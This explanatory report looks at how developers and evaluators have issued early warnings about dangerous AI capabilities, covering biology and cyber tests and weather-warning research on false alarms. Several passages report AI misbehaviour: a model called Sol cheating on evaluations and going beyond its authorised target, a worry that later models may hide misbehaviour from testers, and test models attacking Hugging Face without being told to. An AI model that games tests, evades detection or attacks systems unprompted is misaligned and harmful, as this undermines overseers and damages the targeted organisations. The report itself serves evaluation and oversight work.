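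METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other test scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That conclusion is weaker than a measurement would have been, because the scores came from the company whose model METR was testing and a trend can't reveal a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

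METR's rule is to publish a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. It had no such estimate for Sol, so it published all three figures and explained why it distrusted them. The 11.3-hour figure alone could have reassured people too much, and the 270-hour figure alone could have caused alarm. The high rate of cheating was also worth knowing about, whatever the true horizon was. METR's general reason for publishing before the evidence is complete is that events may move too fast for people to respond once a danger is obvious. It says the world therefore needs "evidence-backed early warnings".

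A good result can be hard to interpret too. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less than Sol, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A few months later, OpenAI reported a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without OpenAI's product safeguards, and Astra did so in 0 per cent. Astra may be better behaved or better at recognising such a test. How much the result shows also depends on the number of runs, as it did for Howe's 18 runs without a false alarm.

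### When "no significant difference" is reassuring

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading mid-2025 AI models without safety filters, and the rest could use only the internet.

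In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant, which leaves open whether AI helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

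Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. A non-significant result is evidence against an effect only if the trial was likely to detect that effect.

Other results from the trial point to some benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored, more participants completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is a better starting point for another trial than a finding to rely on. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as the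 most helpful resource, and the AI models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and reagents.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers who want to claim safety should use an equivalence test. They first decide how large an effect would be worrying, then check whether the data rule out an effect of that size. The paper's example is a fivefold increase in ability. The biology trial's interval ends at 2.62, so the result is reassuring by that standard, but not if a twofold increase would already be worrying.

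They also want trials to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. By a rough calculation, that would take about 90 people if the smallest effect that matters is a fivefold increase from the trial's base rate of 6.6 per cent, and nearly 900 if it is a twofold increase. Few organisations could run an eight-week laboratory trial with 900 people before each new model comes out.

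The biology trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. To deal with such delays, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest working out how past trial results relate to ordinary test scores, then using a new model's scores to predict what a trial would find. This requires many comparable trials, but they found that existing ones were mostly too small and used inconsistent methods.

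### Results that outlive their models

The trial of programmers that led the AI 2027 forecasters to lower their estimate also went out of date quickly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it.

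Becker and colleagues warned that their result didn't mean AI was useless in other settings, or that later models wouldn't help in this one. METR began a second study in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of them, in the second study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
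| 47 new developers, in the second study | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger than these figures suggest, because the developers who liked AI most were often unwilling to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers choosier. It calls the results very weak evidence of how much the benefit had grown, and is redesigning the study.

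In METR's follow-up, the central estimate for the original developers went from 19 per cent longer to 18 per cent shorter, though the two intervals overlap slightly. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a later review of AI programming, describes the estimate as "essentially unchanged". METR had written the new figure as a speedup of "-18%", which is easy to misread.

The first study also suggests that surveys about the benefits of AI are unreliable, since the developers in it were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time. In May, METR (2026) objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a report on the risks of automated AI research. METR thought the survey was too small, its questions too coarse and its framing poor, and that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

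Academic papers often describe old models as if they were current. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models, and ranked the models on an index of general ability by the research group Epoch AI. The median paper's models scored 10.45 points below the best public model at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The shortfall was growing by about four points a year.

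Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the test date for most papers, because only 18.4 per cent of those whose full text they examined gave one. Among 746 papers that gave a date, the median shortfall was smaller, at 3.52 points. Errors in the estimated dates may therefore explain some of the larger figure, although researchers who report dates may also take more care to test recent models.

Of the abstracts, 52.5 per cent stated their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a paper that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, without tools or web search, and whose abstract says that language models fail at medical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor who reads it can't tell how little was tested. The audit doesn't show that newer models would have succeeded, because nobody repeated the tests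 on them. But a paper reporting that AI lacks a dangerous ability could give false reassurance in the same way.

### What an early result must state

Medical researchers have reporting standards for several kinds of AI study, such as CONSORT-AI for clinical trials. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, none covers the most common type of evaluation, in which someone tries an existing model on a practical task. They propose a 13-item checklist for these evaluations, called VERSIO-AI. It is still a draft, and they have asked for comments.

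For an early result, a few sentences can cover the essentials. An evaluator who has found signs that a model can attack routers might write the following:

"We tested the 27 February version of Model X from 3 to 5 March, with reasoning switched on and access to standard hacking tools. It wrote a working attack in 6 of 40 attempts (15 per cent, 95 per cent interval 6 to 30) across eight types of router. Two people spent three days improving the set-up, and the success rate was still rising when we stopped. We checked all six successes for cheating. We will test the final version by 20 March, and will withdraw this warning if that version fails all 40 attempts."

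The evaluator needs to report the model's version and settings because the finished model may behave differently. Even among the papers about reasoning models whose full texts Gringras and Salahshoor audited, only 21.2 per cent reported whether reasoning was on or off. The evaluator also needs to report the number of router types and attempts. If all six successes were on the same router, the result would be weak evidence about the other seven, and the interval would be too narrow because it assumes the attempts are independent.

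A report can include intervals and still be easy to read. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a single sentence to conclude that the model was a low-risk improvement and to give both a central estimate of its time horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, and an interval of 75 to 350 minutes.

Readers can use the account of effort to judge whether the result is likely to be too high or too low. Since success was still rising after three days, 15 per cent is probably too low for an attacker with three months. If the evaluator had found no working attacks after an afternoon's work, readers would have even more need to know how brief the search was, because they might otherwise take the result as proof that the model was harmless.

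The rule for withdrawing the warning has to be strict enough that a correct warning is unlikely to be withdrawn by chance. If the final version still succeeded 15 per cent of the time and the attempts were independent, it would fail all 40 attempts in only about one in 670 tests. With a rule of five straight failures, the evaluator would have a 44 per cent chance of withdrawing a correct warning. A reassuring result also needs a rule for when to recheck it, such as a promise to repeat the test when a stronger model or a better harness comes out.

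## What happened when developers warned before they were sure?

Since 2019, AI companies have been announcing findings they were unsure of. Later evidence has mostly supported their warnings about cyberattacks, while the evidence about biological weapons is still inconclusive. In several cases, only the company that gave the warning has judged whether it was right.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI had a language model called GPT-2, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It wrote passable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but could do badly on technical ones. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such models to write misleading news stories, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk, but gave no probability or date for any of this. OpenAI withheld the model, calling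 the decision an experiment and writing that it was "not sure that it is the right decision".

The company withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, but published a paper and a version 8 per cent of the full size. It promised to discuss the policy again in six months. In May it adopted what MIT Technology Review describes as a "staged release", publishing a version about a quarter of the full size that month, a half-size version in August and the full model in November. Some outside researchers got the larger versions early so that they could study possible misuse.

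In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reports that many academic researchers replied that GPT-2 was just a bigger copy of an older model and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to attract attention. Howard, who had helped to develop some of the methods behind such models, thought the first complaint missed the point because showing that something can be done at all is often the hardest step in technology.

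Howard also estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. The previous model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, and GPT-2 was ten times larger, so 80 processors could train it in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Holding GPT-2 back would give people at least a couple of months to prepare. But a government that wanted to disrupt a foreign election could easily afford $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. Howard did not know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

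OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-sized version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

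OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the model's text, which the company considered too little to rely on alone. When machine-written text is rare, most of such a detector's flags can be false. If it also flagged 5 per cent of human writing, and one text in 100 came from a machine, about 84 per cent of its flags would be false.

Other groups had released larger language models since August, so the delay gave people roughly six months' head start. Willison (2024) notes in *GPT-2 five years later* that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for around $20. He quotes Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement and later moved to Anthropic. Clark still expected well-founded forecasts of AI risks to come true at some point, but thought people had "a poor record" of predicting the timing, scale and severity. Clark considered this a big problem for anyone who uses such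 forecasts to justify policy.

Nobody can score the GPT-2 warning as right or wrong because it did not specify an event. As far as OpenAI could see, the warning was a false alarm if it meant serious misuse of GPT-2 itself before the full release, but it was almost certain to come true if it meant misuse of any language model at any later date.

### OpenAI's biology study of 2024

Five years later, critics accused OpenAI of downplaying a danger. Its *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Participants answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists scored the answers out of ten without knowing who had used the model. The experts who had GPT-4 used a version that did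 not refuse dangerous questions.

With GPT-4, accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither increase was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". OpenAI withheld the full list of questions and the marking scheme because publishing them could have helped an attacker. It had also limited the number of participants, partly to expose fewer people to dangerous information.

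The dispute was about a statistical adjustment called the Bonferroni correction. Someone who runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result even if there are no real effects. The correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would have to meet a threshold of 0.25 per cent. OpenAI applied the correction because it had compared the groups on several measures and tasks. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

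Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the statistical correction was a mistake. It is meant to restrain researchers who search through many results without a clear hypothesis, but this study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had under-reported the risk, probably by accident, and that peer reviewers would have sent the paper back.

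Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better at all five stages, which would happen by luck only once in 32 times if the stages were like separate coin tosses. But the same 50 people answered all five sets of questions, so if the abler experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group, they would have done better at every stage. He also noted that at one stage 4 of 25 experts with the model reached a worrying score, compared with 1 of 25 without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about 17 per cent of the time, and Marcus had picked that stage out of five.

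The study was in any case too small to be reassuring. With 25 people in each group, a single test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.7 times the typical spread of scores within a group. With a correction for 20 tests, the difference has to be about as large as the spread itself. OpenAI conceded that it could have detected only very large effects. It also wrote that missing a real danger may be much worse than a false alarm, while standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms. The cost-loss rule supports that view, and it counts against using a strict correction in a study OpenAI meant as a "tripwire".

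Others also questioned the conclusion. Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that "at most a mild uplift" might overstate what the results showed. Semafor quoted Gizmodo, which suspected that OpenAI wanted to calm policymakers. Marcus proposed a larger study of experts with a single test registered in advance, which would have prevented most of the dispute.

The study gave no lead time for GPT-4 itself, which had already been available for more than ten months. In the same paper, OpenAI warned that future systems might help malicious people considerably. Within 17 months, it announced that it expected such models soon.

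### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. The company says it had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the safeguards, but had said that models in the near future might. It started preparing the safeguards before it had a model that clearly required them, and so had time to test them.

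Anthropic still sold Opus 4 to the public. The new measures blocked a narrow class of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate programs checked what users asked and what the model answered, and the company paid outsiders to find ways past them. More than 100 security controls protected the model from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate and admitted that the filters would sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic explains that it released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary standard, so it did not treat every new model as dangerous.

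*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. One reader of the post was confused about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached the threshold from one it was only treating as if it had. Both models get the same safeguards, but readers can justifiably infer much more about a model that has reached the threshold.

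The closest thing to an outside check came nine months later, when Hong and colleagues published their trial of beginners using leading AI models from mid-2025. The trial did not directly test Anthropic's threshold, and its inconclusive results neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's concern.

People outside the company learned of the classification when the model went on sale, with no earlier warning except the general notice that came with Sonnet 3.7. But the safeguards were in place at launch, and if the danger was real, that mattered more than announcing the classification earlier.

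### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability level it considers dangerous. An alert means that a model may reach that level before the company next assesses the risk. An alert is therefore a kind of forecast, though it has no stated probability.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, reported that the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to trigger an alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google had not yet decided whether the model had reached the dangerous level, but it added safeguards and released the model. It withheld the details of the scenarios and noted that a real attacker would also need specialised skills and access to restricted materials.

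Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) states that the company could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the dangerous level, but that further analysis "confirmed" it had not. This is the clearest case of a developer publishing a precautionary classification and later withdrawing the concern behind it.

Google had changed its definition of the dangerous level in the meantime. In August, a model met the definition if it could significantly help someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. By November, the help had to add to the severe harm expected in the real world, and the definition also covered people with moderate resources. Google does not say in the passage clearing Deep Think which definition it applied. Under the new one, Gemini 3 Pro did not even set off the alert, although it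 scored better than Deep Think on some biology tests. Google kept the safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro anyway.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to set off Google's alert for cyberattacks, and Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro followed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, also set it off, according to its model card as quoted by ConductAtlas. Each time, Google concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level. In one of Google's tests, Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hardest problems, and Gemini 3 Pro later solved 11. By then Google had added a harder set of 13 problems, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them.

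Each of the first three cyber alerts was followed by an assessment that found no dangerous model. If each alert had meant a 20 per cent chance that the next assessment would find one, three such results in a row would be unremarkable, with a probability of 51 per cent. If each had meant a 50 per cent chance, the probability would be only 12.5 per cent. Google could make its alerts easier to judge by stating a probability.

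Critics complained less about the alerts than about missing reports. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report, which critics said broke public commitments. If Google's tests had raised an alert by then, the public did not know about it. Google published the alert for Deep Think when it released the product, so the public again had no advance warning, and waited about three months for the verdict.

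### OpenAI's three notices

Three times since mid-2025, OpenAI has gone further and announced that a threshold was near before releasing a model it placed at that threshold.

| Notice | What followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, 18 June 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High on 17 July | 29 days |
| Cybersecurity, December 2025 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High on 5 February 2026 | About two months |
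| Cybersecurity, 7 August 2026 | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical on 1 September | 25 days |

In the first notice, *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI said it expected coming models to reach its High threshold. It tests its models during and after training, so it had early results, but it admitted that its assessments rested on assumptions that were hard to test.

OpenAI gave no date. An executive told Axios only that "some of the successors" of its o3 model would probably reach the level (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*). He added that blocking even 99 per cent of harmful uses would not be good enough. OpenAI outlined its safeguards but withheld details that could help people get round them. It had already added early versions of the safeguards to models below the threshold, which gave it practice in running them.

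When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, it treated the system as High as a precaution. The notice had predicted that a model would reach the threshold, but the company reported only that it could not rule out that one had. The prediction may have been right, but the classification alone can't confirm it. The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't settle this case or that of Claude Opus 4.

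OpenAI gave a similar notice about cybersecurity in December 2025, and in February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High. Later evidence supports this warning much more strongly than the earlier one. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as High. The attack shows that the danger was real and close, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had deserved the same label five months earlier.

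#### Astra

OpenAI tested Astra for a few days and wrote in the third notice that it could not rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. It published the notice the day after it reached that conclusion. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

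Axios said this might be the first time a leading AI company had promised to slow work on one of its own models because of cyber risks. The Trump administration was then developing a process for evaluating models before release, and a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. Companies still didn't know how long such reviews would take or who would see their models.

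OpenAI gave its evidence in the September announcement. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In trials led by specialists, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

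That is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, because an attack either works or fails. But OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and the evidence it published that day came mostly from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI used its own judgement to decide whether this counted as "many".

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group that included the US government and firms that protect vital infrastructure. She also notes that caution can hurt defenders, since a cautious model may refuse to help someone who is repairing a flaw. Hugging Face had this problem during the July attack, when Anthropic's models refused to help and it turned to an open Chinese model.

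On 1 September Astra was still unreleased and some weeks late. A spokesperson said that the general pause after the Hugging Face attack had caused part of the delay, so we can't attribute all of it to the August warning.

The 25 days were of limited use to other companies. The August notice named no vulnerable software, so a hospital or a bank could prepare only in general ways. By September OpenAI was privately telling the software's maintainers about two of the previously unknown flaws that Astra had found. Everyone else may benefit more from the months before other developers' models catch up with Astra.

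### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, and restricted access to it. OpenAI had treated GPT-2 similarly, but Anthropic was concerned about attacks on computer systems, which testers can measure far more directly than the effects of misleading text.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR both tested the model, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic alone. METR's time horizon figure of at least 16 hours supports the claim that the model was unusually capable. But a model could have a long time horizon without being able to break into a well-defended network, and sceptics without access could not test the model themselves. Howard had made a similar complaint about GPT-2, that people who can't use a model can't easily learn what it can do.

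Anthropic released a safer version in June, and one of its executives told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". The organisations with early access therefore had about two months to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Those without it knew that stronger attacks might be coming but could not use the model to find their own weaknesses.

### How good is the record?

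OpenAI gave three notices, and each time it placed a model at the predicted level within about two months. Even if all three count as hits, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 29 to 100 per cent. The record is also weaker evidence than it seems because OpenAI issued both the notices and the classifications, set the thresholds, ran many of the tests and chose the release dates. A developer that sees a model improve during training can announce that a threshold is near and release the model a month later, so the length of the gap may reflect its product schedule more than its forecasting skill.

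Precautionary rules make the record look even better. Suppose a developer warns about ten models, only three of which have the dangerous ability, and its tests are too weak to rule the ability out in any of them. Under a precautionary rule, it will treat all ten as dangerous, so its own classifications will show ten correct warnings even though seven were false alarms. Without better tests, nobody outside the company could tell this record from a perfect one.

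The same difficulty applies when a developer decides there was no danger. Google cleared Deep Think after its own analysis, and a company that sells a model has a commercial reason to prefer that conclusion. Google consulted outside testers about Gemini 3 Pro and drew on early results from an independent laboratory trial that included one of its older models. This makes its later reassurance more credible, though the testers mostly saw an earlier version of the model, and Google made the final decision.

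Outsiders can check warnings more easily in cybersecurity than in biology. A software maintainer can confirm that a reported flaw exists. Nobody can safely or legally confirm that a model helps people make a biological weapon, so researchers have to test harmless substitutes, and even a trial with 153 people was too small to settle the question. The biology warnings may have been just as accurate as the cyber ones, but the evidence for them is weaker, largely because nobody should run the decisive test.

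The cases are also a biased sample, because we know about each one only through a company's decision to publish something. The July attack shows what the sample may leave out. Forlini reports that a second model played a key role in the attack, that OpenAI had neither released nor publicly named this model, and that the company did not discover the attack for a week. OpenAI had warned about its models' cyber abilities in general, but the public knew nothing about this one. If the attack had failed, the public might never have learned what the model could do. Other laboratories may have had similar models that no incident revealed.

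Nobody can therefore calculate a detection rate or a false alarm ratio from these cases. The number of dangerous models that came without a warning is unknown, and only the cyber warnings have come close to being reliably confirmed or refuted.

The count of correct negatives is also missing, but Google's reports partly supply it by also listing the areas in which a model stayed below the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was still well below it in AI research. If every developer published such a list for each model, and outsiders checked a sample of the verdicts, researchers could start scoring the developers' warnings.

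## Do false alarms reduce trust, and does stating the uncertainty help?

Most of the evidence comes from studies of natural hazards, especially tornadoes and floods, and from laboratory games about the weather. Researchers have also tested how people react to uncertainty in official statistics and COVID-19 figures. None of these studies tested a warning about AI, so any lesson for AI is an inference.

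Some researchers have found that people respond less to warnings, or die more often, where false alarms are common, but others have found no difference. Findings on stating uncertainty are more consistent. Giving a numerical range seems to barely reduce trust in a source, while saying only that a figure is uncertain can reduce it a little.

### Do people respond less where false alarms are common?

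About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so if there is a cry-wolf effect, it should appear there. The share also varies by area, so researchers can make comparisons.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, with other factors in their model held constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. They estimate that the fall in the national ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4 to 11 per cent.

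They also found that false alarms and lead time affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter studied deaths, the outcome that matters most, but could not observe how people responded to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also be dangerous for other reasons. For instance, if tornadoes form very quickly in some places, they will be harder to forecast and to escape.

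For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households within about a month of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked what people had done. Across 804 completed interviews, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have acted. The researchers estimated that a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher cut the odds of taking any protective action by about 18 per cent. If half the residents acted in one county, about 45 per cent would act in a similar county with the higher ratio. They estimated that the same difference cut the odds of taking shelter, rather than doing nothing, by about 39 per cent.

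Residents of counties with more false alarms also trusted their local weather providers slightly less (a correlation of −0.12, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Trust did not significantly predict who took action.

Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence that false alarms reduce protective behaviour, but they urged caution. Only 11 per cent of the households they tried gave an interview, and 31 per cent of those interviewed were over 65, compared with 13 per cent of the counties' residents. Everyone in a county has the same false alarm ratio, so the study in effect compares only 17 places. Two of the 17 events were false alarms, while others included tornadoes in the second most violent category. The statistical model accounted for age, family, planning and experience but not for the strength of the storm, and some people may have done less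 to protect themselves because the storm they faced was weak.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim and colleagues, 2019), found no such effect in four surveys with 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Neither the county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. Lim and colleagues concluded that worries that false alarms make the public complacent may be overblown. Most of the earlier research on tornadoes, hurricanes and floods that Trainor and colleagues reviewed had also found no cry-wolf effect.

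### Do people notice false alarms?

The results may be weak partly because people don't know how many false alarms they have had. About 65 per cent of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Lim and colleagues also found that people overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings.

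The National Weather Service has no system for telling the public that a warning was false. A family that hears a siren and sees no tornado may never learn whether one touched down elsewhere in the warned area. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, people's estimates of the false alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio. Trainor and colleagues found only a very weak correlation, which disappeared once they controlled for other factors.

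People also mean different things by "false alarm". When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted. Another 35 per cent described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few mentioned lies. About 7 per cent described a siren test or a faulty siren, and 2 per cent said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

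Two Japanese studies looked at what people believe about false alarms. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* surveyed 997 residents of the Kyushu region and compared their answers with official records for each municipality. Here too, people's beliefs had no significant relationship with the actual false alarm ratio, whichever definition of a correct warning they held. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* surveyed 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture about a heavy-rain warning during a tropical storm in 2023. Together with the American surveys, that makes four attempts to test whether people who think false alarms are common respond less to warnings.

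| Study | Hazard and sample | People who thought false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|
| Trainor and colleagues | Tornadoes, 804 people | Did not differ significantly |
| Lim and colleagues | Tornadoes, 4,162 people | Were more likely to protect themselves |
| Kyushu study | Floods, 997 people | Were less likely to evacuate |
| Chiba study | Heavy rain, 419 people | Did not differ significantly |

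The results may conflict partly because people's responses to warnings influence how many false alarms they report. Someone who goes down to the cellar at every warning loses sleep each time, and so may notice more false alarms than a neighbour who stays in bed. That would produce the odd result that Lim and colleagues found. But someone who ignored a flood warning may later justify it by saying that warnings are usually wrong, which would produce the Kyushu result.

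The Chiba researchers tried to address this problem by comparing people who before the storm had thought false alarms were common with otherwise similar people who had not. They found no significant effect on any kind of protective action, but their sample was small, at 419 people. If half were in each group and about half of them acted, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 14 percentage points or more.

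Trust may also affect how many false alarms people think they have had. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers reported fewer false alarms, after controlling for the official false alarm ratio. They suspect that trust and perceived false alarms influence each other. They also cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues, which linked trust in the weather service to both missed tornadoes and false alarms, and to what people said they would do in a future tornado. A forecaster who warns less to protect their reputation may therefore lose trust by missing events. But that study relied on hypothetical questions, and people don't always do what they say they will.

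It is unclear how the actual false alarm ratio could change people's behaviour if they don't know what it is. They may grow less responsive through experience without being able to put a number on it. Alternatively, the counties may differ in some unmeasured way. Laboratory experiments can separate these explanations because researchers can randomly assign some people to get more false alarms.

### More false alarms in the laboratory

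In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, students played the manager of a company that keeps roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent.

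Most students also got advice from a computer. It recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing reached a threshold, which was 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent depending on the group. A higher threshold produced fewer false alarms but missed more of the 18 freezing nights. About half of the students with advice also saw the chance of freezing. The table gives their average trust on a scale from 1 to 6 and the average expected cost per night of their choices.

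| Threshold for advice to salt | False alarm ratio | Trust: advice only | Trust: advice and probability | Cost: advice only | Cost: advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 2.29 | 2.38 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2.42 | 2.83 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 2.69 | 2.77 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 2.57 | 2.94 | $1,042 | $997 |

Trust tended to be higher when there were fewer false alarms, but this cry-wolf effect was small. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference to trust, costs or how often the students followed the advice. Showing the probability helped more than raising the threshold. At the 20 per cent threshold, it cut the expected cost by $59 a night and made students more likely to follow the advice. Their trust also rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though this difference could have been due to chance. Students who saw the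 probability and had the most false alarms did about as well ($1,028) as the best group that saw only advice ($1,033).

Students' trust in the advice did not always match how often they followed it. Those who got advice at the 40 per cent threshold trusted it about as much as any group did, but on average they made the recommended choice no more often than students who had no advice. At that threshold, the computer failed to recommend salt on 11 of the 18 freezing nights. A survey that measures only trust could therefore miss a change in behaviour, or suggest one that has not happened.

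The experiment covers a narrow range of false-alarm rates. Even at the highest threshold, more than half of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, so the results don't show how much people would trust a source that was wrong one time in ten.

Bolton and Katok found a similar pattern in their game, in which students either paid a fixed cost or risked a larger loss. They counted a forecast as a false alarm if it pointed to what turned out to be the wrong choice. Each false alarm made players less willing to follow a later forecast that favoured departing from their usual choice. They estimated that each one lowered the odds of following such a forecast by about 9 per cent among players who saw only advice, and by about 5 per cent among those who saw the probability.

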